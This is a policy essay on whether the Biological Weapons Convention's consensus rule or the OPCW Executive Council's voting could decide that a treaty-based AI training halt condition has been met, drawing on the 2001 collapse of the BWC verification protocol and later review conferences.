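# Consensus in the Biological Weapons Convention and voting in the OPCW Executive Council: could either decide that an AI training halt condition has been met?

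## What are the two treaties, and what would a finding on an AI halt condition have to do?

Almost every state has given up biological and chemical weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The two treaties forbid similar things but work very differently. BWC states meet, negotiate and adopt measures if no state objects. CWC states have the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its own inspectors and an elected council that can decide matters by vote.

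Several recent proposals would require states to stop the training of an AI model once an agreed danger sign appears. Someone would have to decide whether the sign had appeared, quite possibly over the objection of the state where the developer works. The two treaties show how states already make contested decisions about dangerous technology together, one by consensus and the other by vote.

### The treaties and their organs

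The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Its 189 parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else obtain them. Each party must also take the measures needed to prevent the development, production, stockpiling or acquisition of these weapons at home.

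No international organisation implements the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The parties rely on regular meetings instead, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. They hold a Review Conference about every five years; the ninth was in 2022 and the tenth must take place by 2027. In the years between, they hold an annual three-day Meeting of States Parties. The 2022 conference also set up a Working Group, open to all parties, which has 15 days a year to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

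The unit's four staff members, who work in the UN's Geneva disarmament office, are the treaty's only permanent staff. They prepare meetings and collect the yearly declarations that states make about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes (113 states sent one covering 2024). They do not inspect anything. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

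The CWC entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, every party belongs to the OPCW, which has three organs:

- The Conference of the States Parties is the principal organ. All members sit in it with one vote each, it normally meets once a year, and it reviews compliance with the treaty.
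- The Executive Council has 41 member states, which the Conference elects for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Western Europe and other states ten; one more seat rotates between Asia and Latin America.
- The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. Its members may not take instructions from any government.

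Sixteen of the Council's seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. The negotiators therefore gave seats to the countries with the most to lose from intrusive control, and an AI treaty that copied the formula would presumably reserve seats for the countries that host the large AI developers. The Council holds three regular sessions a year, according to the OPCW, and can call special meetings in between.

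The CWC therefore separates the people who establish facts from the governments that decide how to respond, while the BWC has nobody to establish facts for its governments.

### Consensus, unanimity and a vote

Consensus means that a meeting adopts a decision without a vote because no participating state formally objects. Unanimity, though often treated as a synonym, is stricter in the usual diplomatic sense because every state has to say yes. Under consensus, a state that dislikes a text can stay silent or put its reservations on the record and still let the text through. A single state can block a decision under either rule, but under consensus it has to object openly.

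Unlike consensus, voting lets a decision stand once enough states support it, even if others object. The states that objected must then accept the decision or defy it.

The BWC's Working Group runs on consensus. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, often describes this as finding a solution that nobody likes and everybody can live with, as Richard Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the August 2026 session. A single delegation can keep a text open. Guthrie reports that when delegates tried to settle disputed wording on geography and gender in the selection of scientific experts, only the United States did not join the consensus, and the wording stayed unresolved that day.

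The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, another Geneva treaty whose parties decide by consensus, is a recent example with higher stakes. In November 2026, its parties spent a week discussing autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted most countries as supporters of work toward a new treaty, but the meeting ended with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes this sort of outcome to the consensus rule, under which any one country can block an agreement and deals tend to contain only what every country will accept.

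OPCW members also try to reach consensus. In the Conference, the chair must spend 24 hours seeking it before a contested matter of substance goes to a vote, and the Council has generally worked by consensus. But if OPCW members can't agree, they can still decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, while BWC members are left without a decision.

### Stopping AI training on a condition

A conditional halt is a promise that states make in advance. Training continues, but if a specified event occurs, training of a specified kind must stop. The event is the halt condition. (Training is the process by which a developer produces a model, adjusting its internal parameters on very large amounts of data; its scale is usually given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform.)

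The idea of a halt condition comes from what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and delays deployment or further development if they are not ready. In a halt agreement, the required mitigation is to stop training.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, is the proposal closest to a pure conditional halt. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come.

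*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) later set out a fuller version. Under its proposal, any model above a set amount of training compute comes under oversight, and the institutes evaluate it at intervals during training. If they determine that the risk is unacceptable, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, states must ensure that development pauses. The recommended provisions do not name a body to settle the matter if a state rejects an institute's judgement. This gap is a problem because the paper also reports an expectation that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, in which case other countries would have to take the results on trust.

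A second family of proposals starts from fixed limits. The draft treaty published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Its *Article IV* would have states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency. The draft also sets a halt condition for the reported runs. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. A similar draft agreement from the research nonprofit MIRI would let a technical body pause a run if its findings alarm it, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

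Enforcing the compute ban means measuring whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, which is possible if inspectors can get the records. The pause power depends instead on judging whether a capability is worrisome, and a state that disagrees has no agreed standard to argue from. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out the book's treaty, does not claim to have solved such problems. It calls the text illustrative and says its drafters are not well versed in international law.

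In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies moved toward conditions of their own, for industry rules or national legislation rather than a treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, but he did not say where the initial limit should be (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). OpenAI's leadership adopted the approach a week later (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO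 Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

Under the conditional treaty, training continues until somebody finds that the danger point has come. Pachocki's version reverses this default, so developers stop at the limit until somebody finds that the safeguards are good enough. This matters a great deal when choosing a decision rule, because a deadlocked body leaves the default in place. Deadlock would let training continue under the treaty, but not beyond the limit under Pachocki's version.

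### Why weapons uplift is a candidate

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to make a weapon that comes from using an AI system. It often appears in lists of events that should trigger restraint. The Carnegie Endowment included the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons among the risks its commitments were meant to address. A bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress in 2026 would let the government block a model's release or operation only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developers' control posed an imminent risk of a specified size. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, independent evaluators would assess whether these conditions existed, and federal judges would decide on the halt. The bill does not cover training, but it assigns the assessment and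 the decision to different people, as a treaty would probably have to do.

Uplift has an advantage over loss of control as a condition because states have already agreed, in two nearly universal treaties, that the weapons in question are illegal. They would not have to start by debating whether the outcome is harmful. Uplift may also be easier to test. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the researcher Righetti that evaluators work backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. The subject has already come up at the BWC, where Meyer opened the August 2026 session by pointing to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

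There is a good deal of scepticism about whether governments would ever sign such an agreement. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. He may be right about the politics. But if governments did sign an agreement, it would have to specify who decides whether a halt condition has been met, or it would break down at the first dispute.

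### Three tests and a test case

Any body that adjudicates a halt condition has to produce a finding that is timely, binding and accurate.

**Timely** means that the finding arrives while stopping still helps. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, explains why late findings are worth much less. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, down to small clusters of chips that could run the dangerous ones. The paper concludes that containment at that stage may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the model would be far easier. The proposals give some idea of how fast a finding must be. The book's draft treaty allows its agency 30 days to respond to a reported run before silence counts as approval, although the agency can extend the period.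 Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A sensible standard is therefore weeks, or a few months at most.

**Binding** means that the finding legally obliges the developer's home state to stop the run, with no further consent needed. Treaties bind states, and most developers are companies, so the state must also have the power to stop the company. A recommendation is not binding, however many governments support it, and neither is a decision to refer the matter elsewhere.

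**Accurate** means that the body finds the condition met when, and only when, it is met. A false alarm shuts down useful work at great expense and gives every state a reason to distrust the next alarm, while a missed one lets the dangerous run finish. Both errors are likely because the evidence is weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of prompts can significantly alter how a model scores, and that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Righetti adds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. A state that wants to contest a positive result will therefore often have a respectable scientific argument.

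Accuracy and timeliness pull against each other whenever training continues during the inquiry, as it does in the following invented case.

> States have agreed that training must stop on any model that meets a defined threshold of weapons uplift. An independent evaluator reports that a model now in training meets it. The developer's home state, a party to the agreement and to both weapons treaties, disputes the report. Training continues until the responsible body makes a finding.

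Neither treaty now gives any body this task. The OPCW's Executive Council may consider matters within its competence that affect the CWC and its implementation, and Article VIII does not mention AI. The BWC's Working Group covers scientific and technological developments as one of its seven topics, but its mandate is to recommend measures to the treaty's parties, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. States would have to authorize a body under either treaty before it could rule on the test case, and for the BWC they would first have to create most of the institutions needed.

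## Why did the BWC verification protocol collapse in 2001?

For six and a half years, BWC states negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, that would have given it the inspectors and voting executive council that it lacks. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

The consensus rule allowed the United States to stop a text that about fifty other countries had accepted as a basis for agreement. Voting would probably not have saved the protocol, because a vote can't make a country join a treaty, and most of the other negotiators did not want a protocol without the United States. An AI agreement that let its members vote could therefore fail in the same way.

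### From an expert study to a chair's text

In the early 1990s a group of government experts known as VEREX examined whether verifying a ban on biological weapons was technically feasible, and identified and evaluated possible measures. In September 1994 a special conference of BWC states set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate.

The group's mandate had four parts, according to slides from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). Negotiators had to consider:

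- definitions of terms and objective criteria;
- measures to build confidence and transparency;
- a system to promote compliance, which could draw on the VEREX measures;
- ways to carry out Article X, the BWC's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology.

The results were to go, "as appropriate", into a legally binding instrument. Some governments mainly wanted inspections, while others mainly wanted access to technology and fewer export restrictions. The mandate covered both, and because the group had to adopt its report by consensus, either camp could hold up the measures the other wanted.

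The Ad Hoc Group started work in 1995 under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth and spent its first two years on preliminary discussion. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that delegates kept revising, putting square brackets around whatever they had not agreed on. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) attached an early version to its report that October and noted that the text did not imply agreement on the protocol's scope or content.

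The brackets were very hard to remove. By early 2001 the rolling text ran to 343 pages. Jenni Rissanen followed the negotiations in Geneva for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Her *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (2001) reported that delegates still disagreed about some of the text's most important parts and that the work was slowing, with only seven weeks of scheduled talks left. South Africa and the European Union, among others, asked Tóth to write a complete text himself.

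Tóth issued the "composite text" on 30 March 2001. It was about 210 pages long and proposed a compromise on every outstanding dispute. Reactions were mixed at first (Rissanen, 2001, *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction*), but the spring session ended in May with applause. Tóth had one more session, in July and August, to finish before the BWC's Fifth Review Conference in November.

### What the draft protocol contained

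According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the composite text would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with a staff of about 250. The new organization would have had the same three organs as the OPCW, and its Executive Council would have had 51 seats.

Each year, members would have declared their biodefence programmes and the facilities most relevant to the ban, such as maximum-containment laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Officials from the organisation would then have visited some of the declared sites. They could make at most 120 visits of all kinds a year. Between half and three-quarters of these would go to sites chosen at random, with no more than seven random visits to any one country. The host would get 14 days' notice and a team of at most four people.

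The draft also covered suspicious or incomplete declarations. If letters and a meeting failed to settle the matter, the organisation's director-general could suggest that the state offer a visit. If the state made no offer within 21 days, the council could vote to impose one at seven days' notice.

Investigations were for more serious cases, in which one member suspected another of breaking the BWC itself. The director-general would check that the request contained the required information. The council's role then depended on what the requesting state wanted investigated and where. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a University of Bradford analysis, sets out five voting rules. All five counted only members present and voting, so an abstention would not have helped either side.

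| Request | Decision rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| Suspicious disease outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
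| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to approve |
| Suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to approve |

The top three rows are reversed votes, in which the investigation goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. A tied vote would therefore allow these investigations, but it would block an investigation of a suspect facility. The rules were stricter for investigations that the host was less likely to welcome. A state that invited investigators onto its own territory after an alleged attack would almost certainly get them, but a state that wanted them inside another country's laboratory would need a majority. The AI test case most resembles the laboratory investigation, because it involves a developer's premises in a country that disputes the accusation.

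Both kinds of investigation in the protocol would have been quick enough for an AI halt condition. To inspect a facility, investigators had to give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host had to let them into the site within 108 hours of that notice, and they could stay for 84 hours, so the process would take at most eight days unless the host agreed to a longer stay. A field investigation, which would examine an area affected by a suspected attack or outbreak, could last 30 days, or longer if both the council and the host agreed.

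However, these votes decided only whether to send investigators. The investigators would still have to write a report, and the council would have to consider it. If the process led to a finding of non-compliance, the council would send the report to all members before the Conference met. The Conference could then suspend the offender's rights or recommend collective measures, but it would normally meet only once a year, so acting on evidence would take much longer than collecting it.

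Investigators would also have to negotiate access with the host, which had the final say and could even refuse to let them take samples at a facility. They could therefore arrive on time and still leave without the evidence they needed. Pearson and colleagues considered this a reasonable balance, since the host still had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying.

### The rejection of 25 July

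The last session opened with broad support for the composite text. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, counted some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, that endorsed it as a basis for finishing the talks. Brazil spoke for 35 of them. Even Iran and Cuba, which had been reluctant, said they were ready to work on it.

On the third day, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". He also rejected the whole approach behind it. He gave several reasons in the speech, which USINFO published in full as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

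The central objection was that the inspections would not work. Only a limited number of plants have the recognisable equipment needed to produce chemical weapons, so states can declare them all and inspectors can visit them regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites. He argued that the draft would have covered an almost random selection of them, and that inspectors would then have visited a random sample of that selection.

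The random visits were meant to increase confidence in the declarations. Seven visits a year to a country with thousands of relevant sites would indeed be unlikely to uncover a secret programme, but a government with a specific suspicion could ask for an investigation. Australia's ambassador replied to Mahley that absolute verification was impossible but that the protocol would still make cheating harder.

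Mahley also argued that visits would harm honest facilities. Inspectors might infer trade secrets from a plant's capacity or layout, and a company that used its right to hide sensitive information might attract unfounded suspicion. He said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme anyone had described in the talks, and so had the most secrets at risk. The host's control over access partly addressed this objection, but it would also have helped a guilty state hide its work, so negotiators could not fully meet one of his complaints without making the other worse.

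Some of his reasons had little to do with inspections. He objected to demands that members of the protocol dissolve their separate export control arrangements, and to attempts to define terms in the BWC, which he thought might narrow its prohibitions. He also warned that any agreement would need the US Senate's consent, and said that even if his government had liked the substance of the text, it could not predict with reasonable probability that the United States would join.

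The details may have mattered less than the speech suggests. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a later account of the failure, according to which a protocol was never a priority for senior political leaders in the US executive branch. If so, a better draft might also have failed.

The other delegations were less united than the count of fifty implies. They had endorsed the text as a basis for concluding the talks, but nobody can know how many would have accepted a final version. Tóth had listed six areas that still needed work, including definitions, declarations and investigations. According to Rissanen, some participants suspected that others were praising the text to score easy points, expecting the Americans to reject it anyway. Australia warned that the outcome depended on much more than the US position, because delegations still disagreed about important matters and some had never shown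 much urgency.

### No protocol and no report

Most governments responded with regret, though Cuba accused the United States of holding the world hostage. The other governments had to decide whether to finish the protocol without the United States.

By the end of the session's second week, the delegations had decided not to go ahead without the United States. Rissanen reports that they would not "do a Kyoto", a reference to the climate protocol that other countries were carrying forward without the Americans. Many diplomats said, mostly in private, that an agreement would be meaningless without the country with the world's biggest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China, Russia and others to stay out if the United States did, which would leave the protocol's supporters inspecting only each other. On 3 August Tóth told the group that an overwhelming majority still supported his text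 as a basis for a protocol, but that delegations considered it impossible to continue under the circumstances.

The delegations then turned to writing a final report. Almost all of them wanted it to record that the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate remained in force, but it took several drafts to agree on a paragraph saying so. They also agreed to invite the Review Conference to consider how the group could still fulfil its mandate.

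Negotiations on the report then broke down over how to describe the session. Cuba and Iran wanted the report to name the United States, and the United States refused. Chile, Mexico and Brazil suggested "one delegation" as a compromise, which Cuba and Iran seemed willing to accept, but several Western delegations would accept only the chair's original wording. As a last resort, Tóth proposed a report containing only the paragraph on the mandate. The Western states agreed, but some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, thought it was not enough. Tóth closed the session without a report in the early hours of 18 August.

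The consensus rule clearly did damage. The delegations had provisionally accepted most of the report's paragraphs, but nothing was final until they adopted the whole report, so they lost all of those paragraphs in a quarrel about blame. A majority vote could have saved the text on the mandate, but it would not have saved the protocol, because the report could not oblige anyone to resume negotiations.

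### The suspended Review Conference

The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001. Late in the afternoon of its last day, 7 December, the United States proposed that the final declaration end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, according to the Acronym Institute. It wanted BWC states to hold annual meetings instead.

John Bolton, who led the US delegation, defended the timing of the proposal to reporters. "This is the last day, and that's when you negotiate," he said, adding that his delegation had signalled the move for weeks. A European official told the Arms Control Association that the proposal had come without warning. Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush* described general shock among the delegates.

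The United States opposed continuing the negotiations, but the other states would not agree to end the mandate. Answering a parliamentary question, the British government attributed the suspension to the lack of consensus on continuing a multilateral negotiating forum (Hansard, 2001). Delegates to the BWC Review Conference (2001) could reach consensus only on adjourning until November 2002. The resumed session reached an agreement that Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, called modest.

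The consensus rule let the United States block a new protocol in July 2001, and in December it let other states stop the United States from formally ending the project. The mandate therefore still exists on paper, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that the creation of the present Working Group does not replace or change it. But nobody has negotiated under that mandate since 2001, so the right to block preserved little more than a legal text.

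### Would a vote have saved the protocol?

One argument against consensus is that it let any of the 56 participating countries block the draft, as NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out. The rule also affected the negotiations long before July 2001. Each delegation could keep the wording it wanted in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, for years without penalty, and Tóth had to write a text that no delegation would find too objectionable. Mahley himself said that the composite text included a number of elements that the United States had demanded on biodefence. Some of the weakness he complained about may therefore have come from the search for consensus.

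A vote would also have forced the other states to support the protocol or oppose it openly. Instead, once the United States had rejected it, governments with doubts of their own could express regret and let the Americans take the blame. Rissanen suggests that some of them wanted this.

Even if the group had been able to vote, and had adopted the composite text with the United States alone opposed, the protocol would have bound only the states that chose to ratify it, which means accepting it as law. If the United States had not ratified, it would have had no duty to declare its facilities or admit inspectors.

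The nuclear test ban had shown this a few years earlier. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, but India still did not sign. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, according to a news story reposted in IslamWeb's *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord* (2001). Every state on a fixed list, which includes both countries, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and it is still not in force thirty years after the vote.

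The vote was still worthwhile because it gave governments a treaty to sign, and the treaty's supporters later built most of its monitoring network. Defenders of voting can fairly say that BWC states got nothing comparable from their six and a half years of work.

The biological protocol would have been easier to bring into force than the test ban in one respect. It needed 65 ratifications, with a minimum number from each region, but no particular country had to ratify it. In principle, its supporters could have taken the composite text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the test ban did with their treaty in 1996, and brought the protocol into force without the United States.

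The protocol's supporters chose not to pursue it without the United States, and this is the strongest evidence that consensus was not the main cause of the collapse. They thought a protocol without the United States, and probably without China and Russia, was not worth having. They may have been too pessimistic, since a smaller organisation could have gained experience with inspections and perhaps attracted the absent countries later. But they objected to the likely membership, which a different voting rule in the Ad Hoc Group would not have changed.

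An AI halt agreement would face the same difficulty at the start. It would be of little use without the few countries that host the leading developers, and those countries would have to consent to it whether negotiators adopted the text by consensus or by vote. The voting rule would matter once they had joined. If the United States had ratified the composite text, 26 council members could have sent investigators to an American laboratory over US objections. The Bush administration was unwilling to consent to this in advance.

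Even after giving that consent, a member could have withdrawn under the composite text on three months' notice if it decided that the protocol jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period was too long for a member to escape an eight-day facility investigation by withdrawing, but it might well have left before the next annual Conference decided what to do about the results.

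## Why do BWC meetings keep to consensus, and what have they agreed since 2001?

The rules of procedure for BWC Review Conferences let states decide matters of substance by vote, but states have never done so. Consensus has helped keep the United States, Russia and China involved. Since 2001, BWC states have agreed on a small permanent staff, regular meetings and a Working Group to strengthen the treaty, but not on any way to verify compliance.

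### The vote that nobody uses

Under Rule 28 of the BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, questions of procedure need a simple majority. On matters of substance, delegates should make every effort to reach consensus and should not vote until they have exhausted those efforts. If a matter still comes to a vote, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and use that time to seek general agreement. The conference then votes, and a proposal passes if two-thirds of the states present and voting support it and those supporters are also a majority of the states taking part in the conference. Abstentions do not count as votes.

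Under these majorities, a few objectors could not block a proposal. The 2022 conference had 137 delegations. If all of them had voted, 92 could have adopted a proposal and 46 could have blocked one. With enough abstentions, 69 votes could have carried a proposal against 34. The president rules on whether a question is procedural or substantive, and only a majority vote can overturn that ruling.

For *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (2021), Revill, Borrie and colleagues asked people who had run or followed past conferences about voting. Most advised against it, because a vote could backfire and divide the parties. But Nicholas Sims, a leading expert on the treaty, thought states should vote if they could not make progress any other way. BWC states borrowed their rules from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have hardly changed them.

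Timing is a further obstacle to a vote. Revill and colleagues point out that a president can seldom claim to have exhausted all efforts before the final day, when a 48-hour delay would run past the end of the conference. The US proposal of December 2001, for example, arrived on the last afternoon. A president could declare a deadlock three days early to leave time for a vote. But delegations tend to save their concessions for the last night, so this would probably look like an attempt to force a vote while they were still negotiating.

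An outvoted state could also retaliate by withholding money. BWC states share the cost of their meetings on a scale based on their UN contributions, and UN financial procedures require the money to be available before a meeting can take place. A large contributor that lost a vote on a new programme could therefore delay the programme by not paying.

Consensus is an explicit rule for the Working Group as well as a habit. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) applies the conference's rules of procedure to the group, but adds that the group will work and must adopt its report by consensus, which seems to rule out any vote.

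### What five conferences agreed

BWC states have reached some agreement at every Review Conference since 2001, mostly about meetings, staff and the exchange of information.

| Conference | What states wanted | Where consensus failed | What they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (resumed session) | Joint work on strengthening the treaty, which most parties favoured | Talks on transparency, verification or compliance, which the United States opposed | Three meetings before the next conference, on national measures and existing international mechanisms |
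| 2006 | Permanent support staff, a new programme of meetings and several action plans | The action plans | The Implementation Support Unit and a new programme of meetings |
| 2011 | Better yearly declarations, regular science reviews and a new programme of meetings | The conference adopted a full Final Document, though with modest contents | A Final Declaration, revised declaration forms and a programme for 2012–2015 with a standing item on science |
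| 2016 | A review of the treaty and a programme of work up to the next conference | The programme of work | A Final Declaration; the 2017 annual meeting received the task of agreeing on a programme |
| 2022 | A review of the treaty and a new process for strengthening it | The Final Declaration | The Working Group, annual meetings and a fourth post in the support unit |

The official documents do little to identify who objected. The 2022 Final Document, for instance, records that the conference could not reach consensus on a declaration, but not which states refused it. This helps governments that want to block agreement quietly and makes it harder to hold them responsible.

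In 2002, according to the Arms Control Association, most parties wanted to strengthen the ban together, but the United States opposed any multilateral talks on verification, compliance or transparency. The compromise left these topics off the agenda, along with scientific developments that could lead to new kinds of weapon. It was close to what the United States had proposed in 2001, which was to hold annual meetings in place of the protocol negotiations.

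The 2006 conference did better and reached consensus. Its president, Masood Khan of Pakistan, discussed several issues in parallel so that he could switch to another when one got stuck, and sent difficult topics to smaller groups. The European Union, a group of Latin American states and a group of seven countries that included Japan and Australia had also submitted fairly similar proposals. The BWPP (the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which publishes Guthrie's daily reports) noted that many people had doubted consensus was achievable.

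In 2011 the parties again adopted a complete Final Document, which Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, called a modest outcome. Its most useful part may be the Final Declaration, in which states record how they interpret each article. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) declares that the ban covers all natural or artificial agents that have no peaceful justification, however they are produced. On that reading, a harmful virus designed with AI would fall under the treaty without amendment. Consensus suits this kind of work because an interpretation that every party has accepted is hard for any of them to dispute later.

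### The failed work programme of 2016

The parties prepared for the 2016 conference more thoroughly than usual. Their preparatory committee met for seven days instead of about two, and a month before the conference, its president, György Molnár of Hungary, named the people who would lead talks on particular topics. The parties adopted a Final Declaration but could not agree on what states should do in the years before the next conference.

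Poor management may have contributed. Revill and colleagues quote Pearson and Sims's criticism that nobody set up a way to draw the different strands of work together in the final week. The criticism is fair, but Rule 28 would have allowed a vote on the work programme however well the president had managed the talks.

Instead, the conference asked the 2017 annual meeting to settle the matter, and that meeting agreed on a programme for 2018–2020. The direct effect of the deadlock was therefore a delay of about a year.

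The same rule then hindered the programme. Experts met each year to discuss subjects such as science and national laws, and the annual meetings had to decide what to record from their discussions. States considered several ways of doing this but could not agree on any. The 2022 conference formally regretted that they had reached no consensus on the experts' deliberations or on possible outcomes. The pandemic, which repeatedly postponed the 2020 meetings, partly explains the slow pace, but not why states could not agree on a summary of meetings that had already taken place.

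### The rescue of 2022

The pandemic also delayed the Ninth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months earlier, and in September the parties had held a formal meeting on a Russian complaint and failed to agree on its outcome (CBW Events, 2022), so there was little reason to expect much from the conference.

A committee of all the delegations spent almost two weeks going through the treaty article by article. After 11 meetings, it ended on 12 December with a compilation of the delegations' proposals but no agreed text. The president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, circulated a draft final document, and delegates spent all of 14 December on the part about future work. A very large majority thought it offered a substantial package, according to the BWPP's *A new draft final document but echoes of the last Review Conference* (2022). The title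 refers to the 2016 conference, which had also reached its last days without agreement on future work. Bencini issued a revised draft on the afternoon of 15 December, and consultations continued into the night.

On 16 December, the last day, the conference failed to reach consensus on the draft Final Declaration, so it dropped the declaration and adopted the rest by consensus at the same meeting. This was the reverse of 2016, when states agreed on a final declaration but not on the programme. In August 2001, delegates had failed to save their report in this way.

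By dropping the declaration, the parties lost the chance to add to their shared interpretation of the treaty after six years of rapid change in biology, but what they kept was probably more valuable. They gave the Working Group a mandate to develop measures that could include "possible legally-binding measures", and one of its seven topics was compliance and verification. They had not given a group that task since the protocol negotiations ended. The conference also decided to develop two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, and left the Working Group to recommend how to set them up.

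States set up the Working Group by consensus. A two-thirds vote might have endangered it, because Russia could have dismissed a group imposed by its opponents. Instead, Russia let the decision through and has taken part in the group ever since.

### The Working Group's unfinished report

The conference urged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that date. By August 2026 it had used 50 of its 60 days for substantive work. Its chair, Frederico Meyer, had turned earlier discussions into a draft report, which delegates are now revising paragraph by paragraph.

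In the draft, yellow marks text that delegates have accepted in informal consultations, green marks text they have accepted in a formal session, and everything else is still open. After the August session, the support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events.

The percentage makes the report look closer to adoption than it is. Even green text is agreed only *ad referendum*, meaning that delegations accept a passage on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they do not, they are not held to any of the passages they accepted. The remaining few per cent also contain the disputes that delegates have found hardest to settle.

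Even moving text from yellow to green was difficult. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the first morning in August, Iran said it had no objection to the first yellow paragraph but would not let it turn green, because it was linked to other parts of the report. France held back a passage because it wanted the annual meeting of states to consider certain recommendations, but no other delegation supported it. The United States asked for more time on a paragraph about verification. Meyer asked why governments sent people to informal meetings if they were going to reject the results.

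A state that gives its final agreement early has less to bargain with later, so the consensus rule encourages even governments that want a report to withhold their agreement until the end. An outsider can't easily tell whether a state doing so is bargaining or trying to stop the process.

Guthrie writes that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft's direction, and that Russia and Iran are the two that have objected in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC. Russia wants the report to address its earlier proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad. It also wants to keep assistance after a biological attack separate from ordinary scientific cooperation, but most delegations see the two as complementary.

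#### American reservations

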